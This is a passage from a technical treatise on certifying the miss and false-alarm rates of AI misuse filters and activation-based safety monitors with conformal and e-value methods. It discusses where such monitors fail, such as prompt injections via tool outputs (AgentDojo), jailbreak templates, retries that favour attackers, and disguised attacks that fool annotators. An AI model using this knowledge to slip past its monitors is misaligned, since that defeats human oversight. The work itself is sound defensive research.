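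In another analysis of the drug data, the analyst relaxed a limit after seeing the results. The analyst used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the average share of wrong selections below a level fixed in advance, but raised that level from 5% in steps of five percentage points until the procedure selected at least 5% of the test pairs. The final level was below the true share of wrong selections, while the simultaneous bound stayed above it. Song's team acknowledge that the bound was often well above the true share because it also covers thresholds that nobody uses.

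An operator would have to adjust the preferred margin before using it on a typical misuse filter. The margin varies with the expected share only between 1% and 99%, and below 1% it stays at its 1% value. For a batch of 10,000 users, the limit on benign flags could then hardly fall below 100, even for a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The operator could extend the range below 1%, but only before looking at the scores.

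## Other ways to choose after the evaluation: held-out data, fixed targets and e-values

A simultaneous bound lets an operator choose a threshold and certify it on the same harmful examples. Other methods also allow some choices after the evaluation, but they have different drawbacks or give different guarantees.

### Choosing on one half and certifying on the other

An operator with 1,000 harmful examples could shuffle them and set 500 aside. The operator can use the other 500 to compare filters, retrain on the misses, plot the miss curve against the false alarms, and change the target as often as necessary. Once the filter and threshold are final, the operator scores the held-out 500. Those scores had no influence on the choice, so the exact binomial bound holds.

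Suppose the operator picks a threshold at which the filter misses 15 of the first 500 examples. If the filter also misses 15 of the second 500, the 95% bound on its miss rate is 4.6%. With 30 misses among all 1,000 examples, the bound was 4.0% for a rank fixed in advance, 5.1% for the Berk-Jones band and 6.9% for DKW. Splitting the data therefore gives a tighter bound here than either band.

However, the second half may not match the first. The filter will miss 16 of the second 500 examples on average, and about three times in four it will miss between 10 and 22. The bound on the miss rate is 3.4% with 10 misses and 6.2% with 22. An operator who needed 5% and got 6.2% can't simply lower the threshold, but could still do so with a band computed from all 1,000 examples.

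Testing a shortlist of thresholds on the second half makes it less likely that the operator ends up without a usable one. If the operator names three thresholds and gives each a third of the failure probability, 15 misses in 500 give a bound of 5.1% on a threshold's miss rate. The operator can also split the data unevenly. With 300 examples for exploring and 700 for certifying, 21 misses in the 700 give a bound of 4.3% for a single threshold.

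For very low limits, an even split needs about as many examples as naming ranks in advance. Certifying a 1% limit with no misses takes 299 examples, so an even split needs 598, while naming 20 ranks in advance needs 597. Splitting is most useful to an operator who expects to change the filter itself.

### Fixing the target and letting the data choose the threshold

An operator who can commit to a target miss rate doesn't need to split the data. The conformal rule for a fixed level already works this way, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to misses that differ in severity. Each harmful example gets a loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall, or stay the same, as the threshold is lowered. The operator uses the highest threshold at which

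(total loss on the n evaluation examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next harmful example is then at most α. If every miss has a loss of 1, this is the same as the conformal rule, which allows 49 misses in 1,000 for a 5% target. An operator could instead assign a loss of 1 to a missed request about nerve agents and 0.1 to a missed request for a phishing email. For a target average loss of 1%, the total loss on 1,000 examples can be at most 9.01, so the filter could miss four nerve-agent requests and 50 phishing requests.

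To see why this works, suppose the operator could also see the next harmful example and chose the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. If the examples are exchangeable, each is equally likely to come last, so the expected loss on the last one is at most α. The operator hasn't actually seen the next example, so the rule assigns it the maximum loss of 1. This can only lower the threshold, and a lower threshold cannot increase the loss.

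The guarantee again holds on average over evaluations. Angelopoulos's team tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing 10% of each polyp's pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results roughly followed a bell curve, the miss rate exceeded 10% in over 40% of the splits.

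*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proposes *upper-confidence-bound calibration*, which gives a guarantee with stated confidence. The operator computes an ordinary 95% upper bound on the miss rate at each threshold, with no correction for the number of thresholds. The operator then raises the threshold from the lowest value and stops just before the bound reaches the target. For plain misses, the paper recommends the exact binomial bound. With 1,000 examples and a 5% target, this allows 38 misses, the same number as the corrected conformal rule. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the two procedures are equivalent in general.

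For graded losses, the paper recommends a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that is tighter when the losses vary little. It also proves that when a loss has no maximum, such as the financial damage from a missed attack, an upper bound that is valid for every distribution with a finite mean must be infinite in at least 95% of evaluations. An operator who wants to bound expected harm therefore has to cap the harm from a single miss first.

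Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply both calibration methods to monitors of language models.

### Why searching is free and changing the target is not

Upper-confidence-bound calibration uses hundreds of bounds, each with a 5% chance of being false, but its overall chance of error is still only 5% because the miss rate never falls as the threshold rises.

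Let t* be the threshold at which the true miss rate is exactly the target, say 5%, and assume that M(t) has no jumps. The operator doesn't know t*, but it doesn't depend on the evaluation data. The procedure chooses a threshold with a miss rate above the target only if it ends above t*. To get there it must pass t*, so the bound at t* must have been below 5%. The true miss rate at t* is 5%, so that bound was false, and the chance of this is at most 5%. False bounds at other thresholds don't cause this failure as long as the bound at t* is true.

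If the operator changes the target to 6%, t* changes too, and the bound must hold at the new threshold instead. If the operator picks between 5% and 6% after seeing the data, the bounds must hold at both thresholds. If the operator might pick any target, the bounds must hold at every threshold, which requires a simultaneous bound.

Naming a few targets in advance instead of one only slightly reduces the number of misses allowed. If the operator names 3%, 5% and 7% and gives each a third of the failure probability, the filter can miss up to 35 of 1,000 examples and still qualify for the 5% guarantee. The limit would be 38 with a single target and 11 with DKW.

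### Several error rates or no natural order

The argument fails for quantities that can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. One example is the weighted average of misses and false alarms that Google DeepMind's researchers minimised. Angelopoulos's team prove that, for such losses, conformal risk control can give an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two repairs. The first replaces each example's loss with the largest loss it has at that threshold or any more cautious one, and the second does the same to the average loss. Neither helps with the weighted average, because the most cautious threshold flags every benign request. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, meaning roughly that adding one example hardly changes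 the loss at the chosen threshold. A loss that only falls as the threshold gets more cautious guarantees stability, but other losses can be stable too.

*Fixed-sequence testing* needs neither property. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe it as follows:

1. List the candidate settings in an order that does not depend on the evaluation data.
2. Test the first setting against the target at the full failure probability of 5%.
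3. If it passes, test the next one in the same way. Stop at the first failure.
4. Choose any setting that passed, using any data, including the evaluation data.

The procedure can certify a bad setting only if it certifies the first bad setting on the list. Because the list is fixed, the first bad setting is always the same one, and it passes with probability at most 5%. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) proves the result the same way.

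A setting can be a threshold, a pair of thresholds in a cascade, or a mixing weight for two classifiers. If a setting has to meet several targets, each test can use the full 5%, because a bad setting exceeds at least one target and passes only if the test for that target wrongly passes it.

For example, suppose the operator of the invented filter commits to a miss rate of at most 6% and a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. At a threshold of 0.5, the 95% bounds are 5.8% and 1.7%, so this threshold passes if it comes first on the list. If the operator had started with 0.3 or 0.8, the procedure would have stopped immediately, because the filter flags 6% of benign examples at 0.3 and misses 15% of harmful ones at 0.8. Dividing the failure probability equally among the three thresholds would remove the need for an order, but the bound on misses at 0.5 would then be 6.3%, above the 6% limit.

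An operator who doesn't know where to start can use several starting points and divide the failure probability among them, or learn an order from a separate part of the data. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) also covers sequential versions that need fewer labelled examples, which could help when experts must label each harmful example.

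### E-values and levels chosen late

These methods all require the operator to fix a target or make the choice using only separate data. *E-values* allow the level itself to depend on the data, but they give a different guarantee.

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose mean is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis, at odds that are fair or worse. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of a payout of $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, so a payout that large is evidence against it.

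For a misuse filter, the hypothesis is that a new input is harmful and exchangeable with the harmful evaluation examples. Let V be an innocence score, for instance 1 minus a suspicion score that runs from 0 to 1. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, use the ratio

E = V of the new input / average V over the new input and the n harmful examples.

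If the hypothesis is true, each of the n + 1 examples is equally likely to be the new one. The n + 1 possible ratios average 1, so E is an e-value. The filter lets the input through if E ≥ 1/α and flags it otherwise.

Now suppose the operator chooses the level after looking at the data, and call the chosen level A. The filter misses a harmful input only if E ≥ 1/A. Whatever A is,

(1 if the filter misses, 0 if not) / A ≤ E.

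If the filter misses, the left side is 1/A, which is at most E. If it doesn't, the left side is 0. Taking averages of both sides gives

average of [P(miss, given A) / A] ≤ 1.

The operator can choose A in any way, even separately for each input. If the level is fixed in advance at α, the inequality becomes the ordinary conformal guarantee that the miss probability is at most α.

The loss of efficiency at a fixed level can be large for a misuse filter, although *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes it as slight. Suppose the invented filter's 500 harmful examples have an average suspicion score of 0.9, so that V averages 0.1. Since V cannot exceed 1, E cannot exceed about 10, and the filter flags everything at any level below about 10%. The filter missed only 4% of the examples at a threshold of 0.5, but that threshold corresponds to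 a level of about 20%. At a threshold of 0.8 it missed only 15%, and the level is about 50%.

A different innocence score can do better. If V is 1 for suspicion scores below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a level of 4.2%, the same as under the conformal rank rule. But no level then gives a threshold above 0.5, so the operator has in effect chosen 0.5 in advance.

### What the average ratio means

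A 95% bound on the miss rate holds for the deployed filter in at least 95% of evaluations. The e-value guarantee holds on average over evaluations and new inputs, so it doesn't limit the miss rate after any particular choice.

Suppose an operator chooses a level of 1% in a tenth of evaluations and 5% in the rest. If the filter never missed anything when the operator chose 5%, the guarantee would allow a miss probability of 10% when the operator chose 1%, which is ten times the reported level. The ratio of miss probability to chosen level would be 10 in a tenth of evaluations and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1.

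In *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference*, Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that, over many independent experiments, analysts should not expect their errors to be as rare as any particular level suggests. Instead, if each error is weighted by 1 divided by its level, the expected average weighted error per experiment is at most 1. An error at a 1% level then counts as 100, and an error at a 5% level counts as 20. This guarantee suits someone who makes thousands of separate decisions and wants to penalize overconfidence heavily, but it is harder to use in a safety case for one filter.

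Gauthier's team also derives a more familiar statement, that the overall miss probability is at most the average chosen level, using an approximation that is accurate when the chosen level varies little. This bound can fail when the level varies more. If an operator chooses 2% half the time and 10% the other half, the average level is 6%. The ratio guarantee would still allow misses in 20% of the cases where the operator chooses 10% and in none of the others, which makes the overall miss probability 10%.

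*Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025), also by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, builds on this approximate statement. The user first limits the size of the prediction set, for example to three possible diagnoses, and the data then determine the level. The user can't observe the average level, so the method estimates it by treating each calibration example in turn as the new one. Under the paper's conditions, the error of this estimate shrinks like 1/√n.

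A misuse team with a fixed review capacity has a similar problem, but it can usually avoid e-values. If reviewers can handle 100 flags a day, the operator can use live traffic alone to find the threshold that produces that many, which leaves the exact binomial bound valid.

### The dispute over the ratio

Researchers disagree about whether the average ratio is the right way to extend an error guarantee to levels chosen late. Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, a paper dated 23 November, argues that it is. He shows that it is the only criterion that meets three conditions:

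- Validity depends only on how often each decision occurs.
- For a level fixed in advance, the criterion agrees with the ordinary one.
- Choosing among valid tests by a coin toss gives a valid procedure, and choosing among invalid tests by a coin toss gives an invalid one.

The main rival to Koning's criterion requires the overall error probability to be at most the average announced level, a condition that Gauthier's team approximate. Koning objects that an analyst can meet this condition by announcing a high level whenever the level makes no difference. For example, an operator could announce a level near 100% for every harmful input that the filter catches and 5% for every one that it misses. The filter could then miss 51.3% of harmful inputs, all at an announced level of 5%, and still meet the condition. Koning's criterion rules this out because the average ratio of error to announced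 level would be above 10.

This is a strong objection to the rival criterion, but it doesn't show that an operator should want either one. A stricter criterion would require the miss probability to be at most A for each value of A that the operator might choose, and Koning accepts that this generally can't be achieved. A simultaneous bound avoids this problem by allowing a 5% chance that at least one of the bounds fails.

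### Choosing the confidence after the evaluation

Unlike simultaneous bounds, e-values let the operator choose the failure probability δ after the evaluation, under the same ratio guarantee.

Suppose an operator has fixed a threshold in advance and wants to show that its miss rate is below 5%. Before the evaluation, the operator guesses that the true rate is about 3%. With x misses in 1,000 harmful examples,

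E = (0.03/0.05)ˣ × (0.97/0.95)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ˣ.

E is how many times more probable the result is at a miss rate of 3% than at 5%, and its mean is at most 1 if the true rate is 5% or more. With 30 misses, E is about 132. The operator can then decide to claim 99% confidence, which requires E to be at least 100. With 33 misses, E is about 27, enough for 95% confidence but not 99%. The exact binomial method at 95% confidence would have allowed 38 misses, so choosing δ late reduces the number allowed by five.

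Chugg's team compare e-values with *alpha-spending*, an older method that divides a total failure probability among analyses planned in advance. Alpha-spending keeps the ordinary meaning of confidence, but it limits the number of analyses and weakens each one.

### Selecting filters and thresholds from the same data

*Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) combines e-values with confidence bands. Its method is for an operator who tests K filters on the same harmful examples, keeps m of them for any reason, and wants a confidence band for the whole miss curve of each filter kept. The method controls the *false coverage rate*, which is the average share of the selected filters whose bands don't contain the entire true curve.

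For each of the K filters, the method converts the largest gap between the observed and true miss curves into an e-value. If the operator selects m filters, the method makes their bands wide enough that a band can fail only if its filter's e-value is at least K/(δm). The share of selected bands that fail is therefore at most δ times the average of all K e-values. The expected value of that average is at most 1, so the false coverage rate (the expected share of selected bands that fail) is at most δ, however the operator chose the filters.

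If the operator selects one filter, the false coverage rate is the chance that its band is wrong, so the result can be compared with other bands. For one filter out of 20, with 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the e-value method has the widest margin of the three methods compared here, at 7.0 percentage points with its best setting. Selecting the filter on half of the data and computing a two-sided DKW band from the other half gives 6.1 points, and dividing δ equally among all 20 filters gives 5.8 points.

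Farzaneh and Simeone's method gives narrower bands than equal division when the operator keeps more than about 2.7 × ln(K/δ) of the K filters, which means at least 17 of 20 or 27 of 1,000. They also give a condition for doing better than a data split. In the example with one filter out of 20, their method meets it only if the split leaves less than 37% of the data for certification.

The table compares the methods for an operator with 1,000 harmful examples, a 5% limit on the miss rate and, where it applies, a 5% failure probability.

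| Method | What the operator may choose late | What the method guarantees | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even data split | Filter, threshold and target, using the first half only | 95% confidence in the miss rate at the final threshold | 16 in the second 500 |
| Conformal risk control | Nothing, as the data set the threshold for a fixed target | Miss rate within the target on average over evaluations | 49 |
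| Upper-confidence-bound calibration | Nothing, as the data set the threshold for a fixed target | 95% confidence that the miss rate is within the target | 38 |
| Fixed-sequence testing | Any setting that passed before the first failure | 95% confidence that all of these settings meet the target | 38 for each setting |
| E-value for one threshold | Failure probability | Average ratio of error probability to chosen failure probability at most 1 | 33 |
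| Conformal e-value, average harmful score 0.9 | Level, even for each input | Average ratio of miss probability to chosen level at most 1 | 0, as the filter flags everything |
| Post-selection bands, one filter of 20 | Filter, threshold and target | False coverage rate at most 5% | None, as the margin alone is 7.0 points |
| Berk-Jones band | Threshold and target | 95% confidence at every threshold | About 29 |
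| DKW band | Threshold and target | 95% confidence at every threshold | 11 |

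## Dependent examples and tests of calibrated monitors

The bounds so far assume n independently drawn harmful examples, but developers often write a few dozen attack templates, such as a role-play or a claim to be a safety researcher, and insert many harmful requests into each. Suppose a developer puts 20 requests into each of 50 templates and the filter misses none of the 1,000 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.3%.

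### Counting templates instead of prompts

A template that gets one request past the filter will probably get others past it too. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the filter either catches all 20 prompts from a template or misses all 20, and that it misses 1% of the templates attackers use. The true miss rate is then 1%, but the filter has a 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, chance of catching all 50 evaluation templates. The developer would therefore report a false bound of 0.3% in 61% of evaluations, although at most 5% are permitted to produce a false bound.

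*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) handles such dependence by drawing one example at random from each group and discarding the rest. If the templates are independent draws from some population of templates, the 50 remaining prompts are i.i.d., and every earlier bound applies with n = 50. With no misses, the bound for a rank fixed in advance is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. Certifying a 5% limit takes 59 templates, so the developer's 1,000 prompts, which come from only 50 templates, are not enough. Choosing the threshold after the evaluation raises the bound to 11.3% with 20 ranks named in advance and to 17.3% with DKW.

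When there are no misses, no method can use all 1,000 prompts to get a limit below 5.8% unless it assumes something about how differently the filter treats prompts from the same template. Without such an assumption, a valid bound has to allow for the extreme case in which the 950 discarded prompts add no information. Adding nine more templates with one prompt each would lower the limit to 5%, while adding another thousand requests from the same 50 templates would not.

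The extra prompts become useful once the filter misses some of them. Dunn's team also repeat the random draw many times and average the results, which makes the answer depend less on one lucky or unlucky draw. Their proof then allows twice the nominal error rate, although the actual rate is usually close to nominal. *Hierarchical conformal prediction*, which Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) review in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, uses all the data and gives each group the same total weight, with one further share for the new group. For a 5% average miss rate on a new template, the shares that the filter misses in the 50 templates can add up to at most

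51 × 5% − 1 = 1.55.

That is 31 of the 1,000 prompts, compared with 49 if the prompts were exchangeable. Conformal risk control gives the same result if each template counts as one example and its loss is the share of its prompts missed. For any target miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%, the method flags everything, however many prompts each template contains.

The right unit depends on the claim. If the developer drew a fresh request for every prompt and wants to bound the average miss rate on new requests in these same 50 templates, the prompts are independent and 0.3% is correct. That bound does not apply to new templates. Drawing one prompt per template covers new templates from the same population, but it weights all templates equally, and real attackers use some far more than others.

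*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) has a test set of this kind. It combines 520 harmful requests with six jailbreak methods, including a role-play and a request for the answer as a poem, and counts the results as 3,120 samples. If a filter caught all of them, treating the samples as independent would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate. For new requests in the same six formats, there are 520 independent units and the bound is 0.6%. For a new jailbreak method, there are only six independent units and the bound is 39%. Even 39% is optimistic, because well-known jailbreaks are not a random sample of the methods attackers will use.

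### The design effect

Survey statisticians often handle groups by shrinking the sample size instead of discarding data. With groups of equal size m, they divide n by the *design effect*,

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same group. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the two extremes. If examples in a group are unrelated, the effective sample size is the number of individuals. If they are identical, it is the number of groups. For the developer's 1,000 prompts, a correlation of 0.2 gives a design effect of 4.8 and an effective sample size of 208, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 95.

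*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, but they can be higher in AI evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect for Anthropic's models on benchmarks with related questions. On a test with 250 maths problems, each translated into ten languages, the standard error that allowed for the groups was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 and an effective sample size of about 700 instead of 2,500. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05. Many developers still don't report any error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for computing such intervals.

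The design effect is only an approximation, and it is least reliable where it matters most for a misuse filter. It corrects the variance of the observed miss rate, but an exact bound also depends on the probability of extreme results, which can differ between datasets with the same variance. The correlation can also change with the threshold, since the misses may all come from one unusual template at a low threshold but from many templates at a higher one. Putting a single effective sample size into the DKW formula therefore doesn't give a proven bound for the whole curve.

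With no misses, the correlation can't be estimated. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, note that the effective sample size is then undefined. Their rule for US health statistics uses the full sample size and requires an official to review the figure. Under this rule, the developer would return to n = 1,000 and the bound of 0.3%. Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero when there are no misses.

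Normal intervals can be unreliable when there are few groups, even if there are some misses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations with grouped questions. The usual normal intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, with or without the correction for groups. For a safety claim, drawing one example per group is cruder but has a proof. The proof still holds when groups differ in size, whereas the design effect then requires another approximation, using either the average group size or, more cautiously, the largest.

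### Several chances to raise an alarm

The choice of unit also affects the false-alarm rate. An AI agent may take ten actions during one task, and a monitor may score each of them. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%.

If each action has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a task of 20 actions has a 64.2% chance of at least one false alarm. Gao uses this calculation to argue that the error rate per action does not determine the rate per task. For a task of ten actions, the rate per task is 5% if the false alarms always occur together and 50% if no two ever do. Collecting more data on single actions doesn't narrow this range.

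The operator can avoid the problem by giving each task the highest score of any of its actions, then calibrating on whole tasks. This leaves fewer examples, since a task with ten scored actions counts as one, but it requires no assumption about how the actions depend on each other. Retries, however, favor the attacker, who needs only one miss and gets another chance at it with each attempt.

### Mislabelled examples

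Even with the right unit, some examples in the "harmful" set may be benign. Let η be their share and B(t) the share of them that score below the threshold. The measured miss rate is then

(1 − η)M(t) + ηB(t),

where M(t) is the true miss rate. B(t) cannot be negative, so M(t) is at most the measured rate divided by 1 − η. This holds at every threshold, so an operator can apply the same division to a simultaneous bound. For the invented filter at a threshold of 0.5, the Berk-Jones bound was 7.7%. If up to 10% of the harmful examples are benign, it becomes 8.6%.

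The correction is small because, at worst, the filter flagged all the mislabelled examples. A good filter is more likely to pass them, because it gives benign prompts low scores, and the measured miss rate is then too high. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the smaller of two new filters missed an average of 9.5% of harmful prompts across seven benchmarks. The developer, Astroware AI, reviewed the remaining errors and judged that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. Astroware AI has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible for a filter with few real misses, because mislabelled prompts then make up a larger share of the apparent misses.

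An operator can bound η by having experts who don't see the scores check a random sample of all the harmful examples, both caught and missed. If they check 100 and find no benign ones, η is at most 3.6% with 97.5% confidence. If the total allowed failure probability is 5%, the operator can use the remaining 2.5% for the bound on misses.

Labelling errors in the other direction are more dangerous. If a well-disguised attack fools annotators into labelling it safe, it may well fool the filter too, but that miss isn't counted because the attack never enters the harmful set. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives examples from HarmBench, a public benchmark, in which annotators seem to have overlooked violations because the request came from someone posing as a professional, such as a journalist writing about a member of Congress.

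The two kinds of error can be about equally common. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a data set for training and testing filters. They agreed with the original label on 72.5% of prompts, changed 12.3% from harmful to safe, and 15.2% from safe to harmful. Among prompts written to disguise their intent, 18.7% were changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the rest. The new judgements aren't necessarily right, but η could be around a quarter if about half the prompts carried the harmful label. The correction would then raise a bound of 7.7% to about 10%.

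No such correction exists for attacks left out of the evaluation set. If the harmful set omits a tenth of real attacks and the filter misses half of those, a measured miss rate of 4% corresponds to a true rate of 8.6%. If the filter misses all of them, the true rate is 13.6%. The evaluation scores can't show which figure is closer to the truth, so a larger evaluation set with the same gap would only make the operator more confident in the incorrect 4% estimate.

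### One threshold for a whole conversation

Schirmer and colleagues tested calibrated thresholds on language models' output as the models generated it. A second model, the verifier, scores the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the safety score falls below a fixed threshold. Each sequence counts as one example, which amounts to calibrating on its lowest-scoring step. They set the threshold by conformal risk control or by upper-confidence-bound calibration, and compared both with two versions of *e-valuator*, a more complex method that trains a separate classifier for every step and combines the results in a sequential test.

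In the first experiment, wrong solutions to maths problems counted as unsafe sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The verifier was a model trained to judge each step of a solution. The other experiments used two data sets of harmful content. One contained long conversations in which testers tried to get harmful replies from a model, and its verifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. The other, FineHarm, contained single exchanges, and its verifier had been trained on examples from the same data set.

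Both simple methods kept false alarms within the target in all the experiments. Among all the methods, only one version of e-valuator exceeded its target, at 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. The simple methods also raised alarms earlier. On the maths problems, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, although e-valuator eventually caught more of them.

Detection depended mostly on the verifier. The simple monitors caught nearly all harmful exchanges in FineHarm, but detection levelled off below 80% on the testers' conversations. Both monitors met their false-alarm targets, but a monitor that misses more than a fifth of harmful conversations is a weak defence. The researchers also replaced the maths verifier with the probability that Mistral itself gave to its least likely token in each step, which requires no separate verifier. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, detection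 fell from over 90% to about 50%. Calibration cannot improve a weak score because it only sets the threshold.

In an appendix, Schirmer's team reversed the procedure to guarantee a limit on misses, which is what a misuse filter needs. They set the threshold using only the wrong solutions. The miss rate stayed within its target, but strict targets caused many false alarms, more for Claude than for Mistral. The team knew of no earlier monitor for language models with a guarantee on misses. They tested theirs only on maths, where wrong answers are easy to generate and to check against a known solution. Harmful conversations are harder to collect and label.

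The number of unsafe examples limits this guarantee too. Claude would produce about 100 wrong solutions to 1,000 maths problems. With 100 examples, we could certify a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence only if the monitor missed at most one.

All of these experiments also drew their calibration and test sequences from the same data set, so they don't test the exchangeability assumption.

### Four monitors under audit

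Gao's audit comes closer to checking that assumption. It covers four settings, all with monitors that read a model's internal activations. In the first, the monitor detects high-stakes requests, and in the second, it predicts whether the model will refuse. The third uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain hidden instructions, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow them. The fourth uses the benchmark of web-browsing tasks, and the monitor predicts failure.

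The thresholds limit false alarms, as in most of Schirmer's experiments. The two studies contain only one test of a certified limit on misses, on maths problems. The table shows the main activation monitor's results on test data, with thresholds certified at 95% confidence. "Detected" is the share of units with the predicted event, such as a successful attack, in which the monitor raised an alarm for that event.

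| Setting | Independent units for calibration | 5% target: false alarms | 5% target: detected | 10% target: false alarms | 10% target: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| Web-browsing tasks | 23 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

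The web-browsing monitor failed because 23 independent units are too few to certify either target. The test data alone contained 2,237 browser actions, but they came from a small number of task templates.

A shortage of calibration data probably hurt the first monitor as well. With 69 units, a 5% limit could be certified only by setting the threshold at the highest score. That threshold produces false alarms at an average rate of 1 in 70, far below the target, and the monitor detects less as a result. More data would have allowed a lower threshold.

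More data would have helped the refusal monitor much less. Even when Gao aimed for 5% false alarms without allowing for sampling error, the monitor detected only 74.8% of refusals, below the 80% Gao had required in advance. The scores of refusals and non-refusals overlap too much for the monitor to reach 80% at that false-alarm rate. Its *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen non-refusal, was 0.93, which makes this weakness easy to overlook. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be usable.

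AgentDojo has the most extreme example of weak separation. A second version of the monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which an attack succeeded. The main version detected two of them.

Part of the difficulty is that Gao ran each case ten times and counted the ten attempts as one unit, so the threshold had to exceed the highest score among the harmless attempts in nearly every case. With one attempt per case and a new threshold, a monitor that used only the visible text detected 5 of 14 successful attacks at the 5% target. With ten attempts, it detected 2 of 38. These counts are small and the two tests measure different things, but an operator can't assume that a detection rate measured under one retry policy holds under another.

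At the 10% target, AgentDojo's problem was a mismatch between calibration and test data. The threshold was the fifth highest of 100 calibration scores, which certified a false-alarm rate of at most 8.9%. The monitor raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 test cases (18.7%). If all 175 cases had been independent draws from one distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17% by the urn calculation, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The two other main monitors each had 15 false alarms, but on the same 75 cases, so they add little independent evidence.

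Gao concludes that the calibration and test cases came from different distributions. Clustering could also explain some of the gap. Gao split the benchmark by user task, so that no task appeared in both sets, but counted each security case as independent. If several cases pair the same task with different hidden instructions, the 100 calibration cases contain fewer than 100 independent units, and the probability of a gap this large is higher than 0.17%. The operator then needs more tasks, because adding attacks on the same tasks won't help much.

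False alarms were also unevenly spread across the benchmark's simulated workplaces. At the 5% target, the text-based monitor raised two false alarms, both in the Slack group. They made up 14.3% of harmless cases in that group, compared with 2.7% overall. Two alarms are too few to estimate the rate for Slack, but if the difference is real, the same monitor and threshold would have produced more false alarms on a test set with more Slack tasks.

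## Traffic that shifts without an attacker

A filter's traffic changes after the evaluation even when nobody is trying to evade it. People start using the system in new languages, paste in longer documents or switch to a newer model. After such a change, a bound on the miss rate still holds for the harmful traffic that the evaluation examples came from, but whether it holds for the new traffic depends on what changed.

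### More harmful traffic of the same kind

Suppose harmful requests go from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and the new ones resemble the old ones. The miss rate stays the same, because M(t) depends only on how harmful inputs score, so every bound on it still holds. The change affects the filter's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct:

p(1 − M(t)) / [p(1 − M(t)) + (1 − p)F(t)],

where p is the harmful share of traffic and F(t) is the false-alarm rate. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented filter misses 4% of harmful inputs and flags 1.5% of benign ones, so its precision rises from 6% to 39%. Reviewers might well think that someone had improved the filter. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If harmful traffic later falls back to one in 1,000, an operator who blames the filter for the drop in precision may raise the threshold and miss more attacks.

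*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), handles this by reporting what the service's precision would be if 1%, 5% or 10% of traffic were harmful. These estimates are cautious because they use the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper limit for the false-alarm rate. The same method gives the invented filter precisions of 35%, 74% and 86% at those shares.

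A rise in harmful traffic can also change its composition. If a news story about one poison prompts many questions about it, the filter's overall miss rate moves towards its miss rate on those questions, which may be higher or lower than the overall rate was before.

### Longer prompts, other languages and new models

Kramár and colleagues provide the best measurements of how a miss rate changes with the kind of input. They fixed each probe's threshold on short prompts, then tested the probe on five kinds of cyberattack data. The table gives the miss rates of the probe they selected, a simpler probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model they prompted to act as a filter.

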